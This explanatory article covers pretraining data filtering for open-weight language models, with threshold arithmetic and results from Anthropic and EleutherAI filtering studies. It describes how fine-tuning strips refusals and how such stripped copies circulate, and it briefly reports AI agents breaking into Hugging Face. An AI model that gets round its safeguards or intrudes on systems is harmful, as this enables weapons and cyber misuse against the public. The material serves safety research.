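# Training data curation for safer open-weight language models

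## Open weights, open data and the reason to filter

Training data curation means choosing the text a language model learns from. Developers do it primarily to improve quality, by removing spam, duplicates and garbled pages. Some now also remove text for safety, mostly material that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. This safety filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the usual safety measures work only while the developer controls the model.

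A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. A current model has billions of them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge, which is a fair first approximation. The model has no separate store that an engineer could delete facts from, and anyone who has the weights file has everything the model learned.

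### How text gets into a model

Training runs in stages, each using different text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pre-training, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program shifts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Web pages are the largest source of text. The developers added computer code, mathematical pages, Wikipedia and PDFs gathered mainly from academic sites.

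Mid-training comes next and is much shorter. It uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding, question answering and step-by-step reasoning. Only about a quarter of this mix is web pages. More than half is synthetic by the developers' own labels, meaning that software, usually another language model, generated or rewrote it. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model therefore has to check model-written text as well as human-written text. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, then train Olmo 3 to handle long documents. Many accounts count this stage as part of mid-training.

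Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. The data consist of example conversations and worked solutions, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with checkable results that the model is rewarded for solving. Developers usually also teach the model to refuse some requests at this stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training total.

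The proportions vary between developers, mostly in the share given to mid-training. A second model in the same paper had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and long-document training, and 37.5 billion of post-training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 1 trillion of mid-training for the Nemotron-4 models. The reported figures for post-training are tiny by comparison. By volume at least, a model has therefore seen nearly everything it could learn about a subject such as virology before post-training, the stage that teaches refusals.

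The earlier stages of training also take much longer. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training and mid-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 days. A developer can therefore fix faulty refusals within days, while fixing a mistake in the pre-training data takes weeks. This partly explains why safety work has concentrated in post-training.

### Weights without data

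Publishing a model's weights and publishing its training data are separate decisions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3, its most powerful model, on July 27, 2026. Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that developers may download, fine-tune (train further, usually on a small set of examples) and deploy the model. As Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, releasing weights does not necessarily give developers access to the training data or unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model.

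Olmo 3 is an open-data model. The Allen Institute released the weights, the exact mix of tokens that went into them, and the larger pools from which it drew that mix, 9 trillion tokens in the case of pre-training. An outsider can search this corpus for a hazardous document, or take the document out and train again. With weights alone, an outsider can only question the finished model and guess at what went in. (Openness has finer grades than these two, but the two are enough to follow the dispute over releasing weights.)

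### The dispute of 2026

One reason for Moonshot to give away an expensive model like Kimi K3 was a shortage of computing capacity. Three days after it unveiled the model, demand had overwhelmed its computers and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's machines and help it compete with American systems whose developers keep their weights private.

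Kimi K3 came close enough to those systems to alarm people in Washington, and officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. It argues on commercial grounds that open models let small firms and universities build on an advanced model without training one, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. It also argues on safety grounds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let many more people look for flaws. Twenty-five organisations signed the July 24 text. The list had grown to more than 270, including Google and OpenAI, when Microsoft closed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support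 open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on its website. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries about models that do have such capabilities, because guardrails on them are hard to apply, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he argues, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

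Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run downloaded models, but that does not settle who is right. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the letter's argument is based mainly on computer security, while Amodei's strongest example comes from biology. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The letter could therefore be right about computer security and Amodei right about biology.

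Even in computer security, the record of open-weight models is mixed. CBS News reports that after agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards of closed ones misclassified their work as an attack. But Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's open-weight model against organisations in 14 countries. They also report that by November 2026 Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs.

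Even the industry letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

### Why refusals do not hold

When a chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, the developer has several ways to stop a user from getting help with a weapon. The model may refuse, or a separate program may screen the question or the answer. The developer can also look at patterns of use and close an account, as Anthropic did with users whose requests could have supported the development of biological weapons. If a new trick gets past these safeguards, the developer can quickly change the model for every user.

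When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on private hardware, the screening program, the account and the overnight correction no longer apply. Only the model's refusals remain, and they are the weakest of these safeguards. Post-training on refusals makes the model likely to decline certain requests, but it does not reliably remove the knowledge needed to answer them, which pre-training spread through the same weights. A fairly small amount of further training can undo the refusals and leave that knowledge usable. *Deep Ignorance*, which reports experiments by EleutherAI, a research group that itself publishes open models, calls safeguards of this kind trivial to bypass by fine-tuning, "even accidentally". A company that adapts a model to its own documents, with no harmful intent, may therefore weaken the refusals without noticing.

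Few people need to remove a model's refusals themselves, since altered copies circulate. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals stripped out. That is a broad claim from someone with a commercial interest in the problem, but CBS News did find more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual label for such copies. The count is based on labels, so it doesn't show how well each removal worked.

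If someone finds a serious flaw after release, the developer can publish a better version and ask people to use it, but nobody has to. The old file still works for anyone who has kept a copy.

At least one large developer of open-weight models, DeepSeek, has to test any model it plans to publish as others could run it, without the safeguards of DeepSeek's own online service. The company's risk framework of December 2026 sets this requirement, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). For models in the highest of the framework's three capability tiers, DeepSeek may not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Because testing without the service's safeguards measures what the model itself can do, a developer who wants to pass has to change the model's capabilities.

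### Nothing to unlock

Data filtering removes text that teaches a dangerous skill before the model trains on it. The model should then not acquire the skill, and someone who strips out its refusals should gain little. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses. Further training can remove a habit of refusing, but to restore the missing knowledge, an attacker has to find it and put it into the model.

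The idea assumes that the filter catches the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents, and that the model cannot piece the knowledge together from the harmless science that remains. A real filter can only approach these conditions. After release, users can also train the model on new text or paste a document into the conversation, which may supply what the filter removed. EleutherAI and its partners tested the idea by training models from scratch with and without the suspect material. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that, for cyberattacks, removing such material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but imperfect.

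### Other filters in the same pipeline

A developer that says it filters its training data may be filtering for permission, privacy or quality rather than for anything to do with weapons. The PDFs collected for Olmo 3 went through all three kinds of filtering. The crawler skipped paywalled papers and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the pages crawlers should not visit. These steps concern permission, which is closely related to copyright. Text extraction and early checks for language and spam left 160 million documents. The team then removed near-duplicates, which made up 2.3% of the collection. To filter for privacy, the team used one model to look for personal information and another to classify the type of document. Rules combined the two results, so that a conference paper with its authors' names and employers was kept but a bank statement with the same details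 was removed. This step removed 4.9% of the remaining documents. Finally, rough quality checks, such as whether more than 30% of a document consisted of tables, left 108 million documents.

None of these steps checks whether a document could help someone do harm. A well-written review article on how a dangerous virus spreads would pass them all, because it is in English, unique, meant for publication and free of private details. Quality filters can even work against safety. For its web text, the Olmo 3 team raised the share of science and technology, discarded the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a hazardous but excellent page might enter training several times. A safety filter has to pick out, by subject, some of the text that the quality filter rates highly.

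This is why readers learn little when a developer says only that it "filtered the data". EleutherAI notes that some companies report filtering for safety, but that none reports its method, how much data it removed or a precise measure of the effect on the model.

### Dual-use knowledge and its stand-ins

Hazardous text is hard to pick out because much of it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate work and serious harm. The investigators at Hugging Face needed to take apart an attacker's code, a skill that attackers also need. Someone who designs a vaccine and someone who wants to make a virus worse will read many of the same papers. A filter acts on the text regardless of who will later ask the question, so it removes the same material for both kinds of user.

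Dual-use knowledge also makes a filter hard to test. The most direct test would be to ask the model how to make a weapon and have experts grade the answer, but the test itself would be hazardous, so nobody could publish it for others to repeat. Researchers therefore use proxy benchmarks, which test fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. The best known for biology is WMDP-Bio, the biological part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on what a person would need to understand before attempting anything dangerous. Because the questions are safe in themselves, EleutherAI could be fairly open about its data and results.

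Each question has four options, so the baseline for every result is the 25% that blind guessing scores on average. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to *k* = 0.2, meaning the model knows only a fifth of the answers. With 1,200 questions, pure guessing will score between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 95% of cases, so differences between scores within that range are not meaningful.

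The wording of the options can reveal the answer even to a model with no knowledge of biology, and EleutherAI had to take steps against such shortcuts. A score somewhat above 25% may therefore overstate a model's knowledge. A score at 25%, the level expected from guessing, is better evidence, but only about the questions asked. It makes it likely that the model lacks the surrounding science, and one must then infer that it also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

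## How a filtering threshold trades safety against coverage

A safety filter usually consists of a classifier and a threshold. The classifier, often a small language model, has learned from labelled examples to tell hazardous documents from harmless ones. It gives each document in the training data a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for closer resemblance to the hazardous examples. The filter removes every document that scores above the threshold, which the developer picks. Lowering the threshold removes more text, including some harmless documents, because those on related subjects also get fairly high scores.

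Three ratios describe what a filter does at a given threshold:

- recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents
- precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed
- false positive rate = harmless documents removed ÷ all harmless documents

Recall measures the safety side of the trade. Coverage is the range of legitimate subjects, communities and styles of text left in the data. The false positive rate is only a rough guide to the loss of coverage, because it counts every harmless document equally, whatever its subject.

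### Hazardous text is rare

Suppose a hypothetical corpus has 400 million documents, of which 400,000 (0.1%) are hazardous and 399.6 million are harmless. Suppose also that the filter has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate at a low threshold, and 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate at a high threshold.

| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 380,000 | 320,000 |
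| Hazardous documents missed | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 8 million | about 400,000 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 44% |

At the low threshold, the 2% false positive rate applies to nearly 400 million documents, so the filter removes 21 harmless documents for every hazardous one. At the high threshold, it wrongly removes only one harmless document in a thousand, but more than half of what it removes is still harmless.

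The odds that a removed document is hazardous equal the odds for the whole corpus multiplied by the filter's recall and divided by its false positive rate. Here the corpus odds are 1 to 999. At the low threshold, they are multiplied by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, so a removed document is still much more likely to be harmless than hazardous. At the high threshold, they are multiplied by 800, which makes the odds close to even.

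This makes reported classifier accuracy hard to interpret. Researchers often give an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. On a test set that is half hazardous, the low-threshold filter would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.96. On the invented corpus, the same filter would have an F1 of 0.09, even with the same false-positive and false-negative rates.

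Test sets contain a larger share of hazards than real data because a sample at the real ratio would contain too few to calibrate on. The same problem arises in screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes a screening method calibrated on one hazard for every two benign items, although hazards make up far less than 1% of the items in real use.

The rarity of hazardous documents also makes recall hard to check. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a few hundred removed documents and counting the mistakes, but estimating recall requires finding hazardous documents among those the filter kept. In the invented corpus, a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen kept documents would find about two missed hazards on average at the high threshold, and quite possibly none at the low one.

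### Weighing a miss against a wrong removal

If each missed hazardous document does damage *M* and each wrongly removed harmless one does damage *R*, the total damage from a threshold is *M* times the number of misses plus *R* times the number of wrong removals. In the example, moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 60,000 more hazardous documents and discards about 7.6 million more harmless ones, so the low threshold is better if one miss does more damage than about 127 wrong removals.

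The same reasoning applies to a single document. If the document has probability *p* of being hazardous, the expected loss is *pM* from keeping it and (1 − *p*)*R* from removing it. The developer should remove it when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *M*). If *M* is 127 times *R*, this threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%. A developer who weighs misses this heavily should therefore remove even a document that has a 99% chance of being harmless.

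However, the classifier's score can't be used directly as *p*, because it reflects the mix of examples the classifier learned from. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of hazardous and harmless examples, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a document is hazardous are 9 to 1. In the invented corpus, where harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1, the odds for the same document are only 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

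All this is straightforward once *M* and *R* are known, but nobody has measured them, and there are good reasons to doubt that either is a single number. The harm from missed documents does not simply add up, since 20,000 that all repeat one harmless-looking fact may do less harm than a single detailed one. The harm probably also depends on the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that the filter misses.

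The harm from wrong removals also depends on which documents are removed. Eight million documents are only 2% of the invented corpus, and losing them at random would hardly affect the model, but wrong removals cluster around the target subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the documents that a classifier ranked as most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. In their largest model, of about 1 billion parameters, loss (a measure of error) rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general ones. Some of the increase on biology questions may be unavoidable because the two subjects overlap, but an average over the whole corpus would hide it.

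Even with good measurements, people would disagree about how much worse it is to miss a harmful document than to remove a harmless one. Each miss slightly raises the chance of a rare catastrophe, while wrong removals make the model a little less useful to many people, most of whom have no say in the threshold.

In practice, researchers choose thresholds in other ways, each of which implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a wrong removal. EleutherAI deliberately removed too much text to limit misses. Glarou and Jaggi fixed the share of text to remove. Rathi and Radford, who also used medicine as their stand-in, mostly chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on held-out text, so that they could compare methods fairly. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, that threshold is half the F1 score it achieves. With an F1 of about 0.9, the filter removes text that is at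 least 45% likely to belong to the target, so it treats a miss as only about 1.2 times as bad as a wrong removal. That ratio is reasonable for an experiment on medical text, but hardly anyone would accept it for text about weapons.

### A cheap first stage

Running a good classifier on billions of pages is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high cost, filtering errors and harm to data quality as obstacles to filtering large training sets. A common solution is to approve most documents with a test that needs very little compute, such as a search for listed words, and run the classifier only on the rest.

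The classifier cannot catch a hazardous document that the word list has already cleared. If the word list catches a share *r*₁ of the hazardous documents and the classifier catches a share *r*₂ of those it sees, the recall of the whole filter is *r*₁ × *r*₂, which can never be higher than *r*₁, however good the classifier is. False positive rates multiply in the same way, so the combined filter removes fewer harmless documents. The compute needed per document is the word list's compute plus the classifier's compute multiplied by the share of documents that reach it.

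To continue the invented example, suppose a word list flags 97% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier then has to read only the flagged documents, which number about 32 million, or 8% of the corpus. If it performs as before at its low threshold (recall 95%, false positive rate 2%), the combined recall is 92%, and wrong removals drop from 8 million to about 640,000. The developer misses 11,400 more hazardous documents but keeps over 7 million more harmless ones and avoids most of the computing cost.

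That result is too optimistic because it assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the word list's. Both may wrongly flag an ordinary virology paper, though they rarely flag a page about gardening. In the worst case, every harmless document that the classifier would wrongly remove also contains listed words, so adding the word list saves none of them and the total stays at 8 million. The total for a real pipeline should fall between 640,000 and 8 million, and finding where requires testing the classifier on text that the word list has flagged.

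EleutherAI's word list cleared 91.58% of the pre-training documents. Running the classifier on the rest took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. If the flagged documents were of average length, running it on everything would have taken roughly 10%. Adding the classifier also reduced the share of mid-training documents removed from 9.36%, with the word list alone, to 4.96%. It is harder to say how many of those spared documents were hazardous, for the reasons given above.

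### Anthropic's experiment of 2025

The figures so far describe documents, but a filter is meant to change what the model learns. The only way to test this is to train models on filtered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did so in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and comparing results across thresholds.

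The researchers first compared several ways to score documents. Two relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. One prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the constitution to flag text that violated it, and the other fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples. Another method compared how well two models predicted a document, one ordinary and one trained on harmful CBRN text. If the second model predicted the document much better, the document probably resembled the harmful material. The methods that needed the least compute were fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and a search that measured how densely a document mentioned items on a list of CBRN names.

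The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some with a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark of school and university subjects. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP proxy benchmark. On this synthetic set, the prompted Sonnet classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small classifier for the full scan and tried it alone, with the list of names, and in a two-step filter with prompted Sonnet. The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove, which checks precision but not recall.

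The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse just because it had less training data. They describe the models as medium-sized but don't give a parameter count. They used WMDP questions to measure harmful knowledge. To measure harmless capabilities, they tested chemistry and biology, the subjects most at risk from an overly broad filter, as well as mathematics, MMLU as a whole, code and prose.

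To put multiple-choice results on one scale, the team divided the filtered model's margin above random guessing by the unfiltered model's margin. A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model did no better than chance. For code and prose, the team used a similar score based on how well the models predicted the text. They plotted the harmful score against each harmless score, with a point for each threshold. Aggressive filtering did most of its damage in chemistry and biology. With the filter they chose, the small classifier alone, four of the five harmless measures showed no apparent harm. The mathematics score was noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

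Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. The two-step filter with Sonnet did worse than the small classifier alone, and models trained on its output scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. It was the worst of the three filters, even though Sonnet had the best F1 of the classifiers. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had done well.

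At the selected threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. None of the harmless measures dropped significantly. The 33% reduction reported in the announcement refers to accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the earlier formula for guessing, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

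The drop is very probably real. If the 0.4 points are standard errors and the two measurements are independent, a difference of 2.9 points is about five standard errors from zero. The percentage reduction is much less certain, because dividing by a margin of only 8.7 points magnifies every error. Under the same assumptions, it could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. Clues in the wording of the options add more uncertainty. If, say, 3 of the 8.7 points came from such clues, the filter removed half of the real knowledge instead of a third.

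Testing a filter on a model that would know only 12% of the answers without it can show that the filter has an effect and that the effect is fairly specific to the subject, but not that the filter would keep a strong model harmless. A model that would otherwise know 80% of the answers might also lose a third of its knowledge and still know more than half of them. It might lose less, because a stronger model can get more out of the remaining text. EleutherAI made it possible to measure a larger drop by training its unfiltered model to 50% accuracy on the biology questions, 25 points above chance.

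The choice of threshold also makes the result look a little better than it should. The team picked 0.939 after seeing how several thresholds performed, then took the headline figure from the same curves, so part of its advantage is likely to be luck. Testing 0.939 on a fresh set of questions would have removed this doubt.

### An earlier sweep, for toxic text

Earlier research tested thresholds for filtering toxic text by training models on the filtered data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to test data preparation practices that most developers chose by intuition. They scored toxicity with Google's Perspective API, which rates how insulting, profane or threatening a text is, then filtered at five thresholds and trained a model on what was left each time. The table gives their results for C4, a large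 set of English web pages from 2019, as percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4.

| Threshold | Text kept | Toxic text generated | Recognising toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Each lowering of the threshold made the model less likely to produce toxic text but also slightly worse at recognising it, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model for moderation. The last one removed another 15% of the corpus and nearly tripled the loss in recognition. No setting in the table is best for every purpose. The model that recognised toxicity best was trained on data from a reversed filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

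A threshold that suits one corpus may not suit another. On the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and research papers, the 0.3 threshold removed about as much text as on C4 but cut toxic generation by only 31%. The study also used Perspective to score both the training data and the models' output, so both counts would miss any kind of abuse that Perspective fails to detect. The work on weapons has a similar circularity, because Chen and colleagues chose their filter by its effect on WMDP scores and also based their headline result on WMDP.

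Longpre and colleagues did not replace the text they filtered out, and they acknowledge that having less text may partly explain the decline in question answering. Anthropic's experiment addressed this problem by using matched datasets, in which other text replaced what the filter removed. Measures of harmless capabilities mostly held steady, but the comparison between the two studies is loose because their subjects, models and tests all differed.

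The same researchers also found that filtering C4 for quality improved question answering, even though it left the model less text to learn from. The mildest threshold, which kept 91% of the text, worked best on average. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that quality filters lose their advantage when the model is large enough and trains for long enough. Under those conditions, training on the unfiltered pool of web pages produced the best predictions. The best quality threshold may therefore depend on model size and training length, so a value tuned on a small model may not hold for a large one.

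This isn't directly a mark against safety filters, since they are meant to prevent learning rather than improve it. But a developer can't assume that a safety filter will make up for lost coverage by also removing low-quality data.

### Does a better classifier make a more ignorant model?

Anthropic's two-step filter suggests that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well a filter works. But when Rathi and Radford improved one type of classifier step by step, filtering became more effective as scores rose. They also randomly flipped a share of their best classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors had a diminishing effect. Accuracy does seem to predict how well a filter works when everything else stays the same.

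A classifier's F1 score predicts much less across different kinds of filter. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had an F1 of 0.94, while the classifier they used to remove single words and phrases had only 0.89. Removing words and phrases still gave the better trade-off between lost medical knowledge and lost biology knowledge. Comparing the two scores is of little use because one counts whole documents and the other counts fragments of words.

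Random label flips are also less harmful than real mistakes, which tend to cluster. A classifier with 95% recall might miss one document in twenty on every topic, or it might miss an entire specialty and catch everything else. In the second case, a model trained on the filtered data could learn the specialty in full. Glarou and Jaggi raise the problem of missed subfields and say that they did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier. They also note that the classifier sorted some of their test text, so the test could share its errors, and they therefore tested on outside collections as well.

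A classifier sorts documents by topic, but a model can learn about a subject from documents on other topics. Glarou and Jaggi therefore call even refined filters a proxy for the knowledge that the final model acquires. The only direct way to check that knowledge is to train and test a model at each threshold, which is expensive.

Few teams have tested a safety filter by training models at several thresholds, though the method is well established in other kinds of filtering. *FineWeb2* (2025), for example, describes setting a confidence threshold for each language by training a model on 30 billion tokens at each of several candidate values. In safety work, Longpre and colleagues used the method on toxic text, and Rathi and Radford used it on medical text as a stand-in. The Anthropic study appears to be the only published example for text about weapons, and it reports its results as plotted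 curves without a table of values. EleutherAI trained models with a stronger and a weaker filter, but the filters differed in whether a classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents, not in the classifier's threshold.

Rathi and Radford's sweep is the most informative about very low thresholds. They removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and found that removing more made the models somewhat worse in every subject. But with larger models, heavy filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge, the target, and keeping other knowledge. Their explanation is that a low threshold removes nearly all of the target but leaves some of everything else, and a larger model needs fewer examples to learn from what is left. They conclude that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer sets the threshold low enough and trains a large enough model. The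 largest model in the sweep had 521 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern continues at the size of current open-weight models. Larger models' ability to learn from few examples could also make filtering less effective, because they could learn more from each target document the filter misses.

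## Whether filtering survives the release of the weights

Once the weights are public, users can retrain a filtered model or give it documents containing what the filter removed. A team led by Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute tested how well filtering withstands this. They built a filter for hazardous biology, trained models with and without it, and then tried to undo its effect. They published the results as *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

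### How the team built its filter

The team took its examples of hazardous text from the WMDP benchmark's biology papers, which were already sorted into 24,453 on subjects close to biological weapons and 66,360 on general biology. The first group includes the papers on which the benchmark's questions are based.

A language model built the word list by extracting scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing from 15,231 papers in the hazardous group. On a second pass, it kept only terms that were connected with biological risk when taken alone. The team then dropped terms too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data.

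A document with two or more listed terms goes to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of a small language model called ModernBERT-Large. The classifier takes context into account, so it should let through a public notice about covering your mouth when you cough, even though the notice may use listed terms. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. Because research papers differ so much from most web pages, the team had one language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had another label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier processes long documents in pieces, and the whole document is removed if any piece scores above the threshold.

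The team set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the mid-training documents, and did little tuning to avoid overfitting. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal.

The accuracy table in the study's appendix covers only the word list. On test papers and their rewritten versions, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of 58%. When web pages were added, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. But those web pages had all been flagged by the word list already, so it could not miss any of them. The second set of figures is almost exactly what one gets by assuming that the list flags every web page. The 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and to versions of them rewritten to imitate other formats. Recall on ordinary web pages, which make up nearly all of the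 corpus, remains unknown, although EleutherAI concludes that the filter probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents.

Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much compute as training one model. About 70% of that went on preparation that a developer has to do only once, mostly having language models write and label examples. Classifying the flagged documents took about 0.25% of training compute. Classifying every document would probably take about 3%, rather than the 10% estimated by assuming that the whole 0.83% went on classification.

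### The difference between the strong and the weak filter

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pre-training used 500 billion tokens of English web pages, about 410 million documents. Mid-training used 50 billion tokens, half of them from more web pages and nearly a third from academic papers and Wikipedia. The team used more scientific text than usual in this stage so that the unfiltered model would know enough for filtering to make a measurable difference. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, repeating a little of the remaining data to replace what had been filtered out.

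The study's main results compare an unfiltered model with two filtered ones, which it calls strong and weak. In pre-training, both filters use only the word list and remove every document it flags, 8.42% of documents, or about 34.5 million. In mid-training, the strong filter again removes everything the word list flags, 9.36% of documents. The weak filter runs the classifier on the flagged documents and removes only those above the threshold, 4.96% of documents. It replaces them with flagged documents that passed the classifier, to keep the share of science about the same.

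The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last 9% of their training, mainly in about 4 million documents. Comparing them shows whether it is worth having a classifier recheck flagged text in mid-training, but it shows little about thresholds.

The team trained the models needed to compare thresholds properly. For one, the classifier filtered both stages of training data at a threshold of 0.0105. For another, it filtered both stages at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of pre-training documents and 2.02% of mid-training documents. The study's table of filter combinations includes the first model but not the second. Both models' weights are public, so anyone could run the missing tests.

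### What the filtered models knew

On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. To limit such shortcuts, the team showed three other language models the options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly, leaving 868 multiple-choice questions. The team also put 1,076 questions in a completion format that never shows the model the options side by side. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

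| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Classifier in pre-training only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

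On completion questions, every filtered model scored about as well as guessing would. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored 9 to 12 points above chance. After correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% on the multiple-choice questions, while the models with the strong and weak filters scored about 14% and 12%, so filtering removed only about half of the knowledge measured by this format. Some of the filtered models' remaining score may come from clues in the wording, since a question stayed in the test if even one of the three other models got it wrong.

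Unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the low scores. The team gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model nearly 100,000 practice questions, none of which the word list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same.

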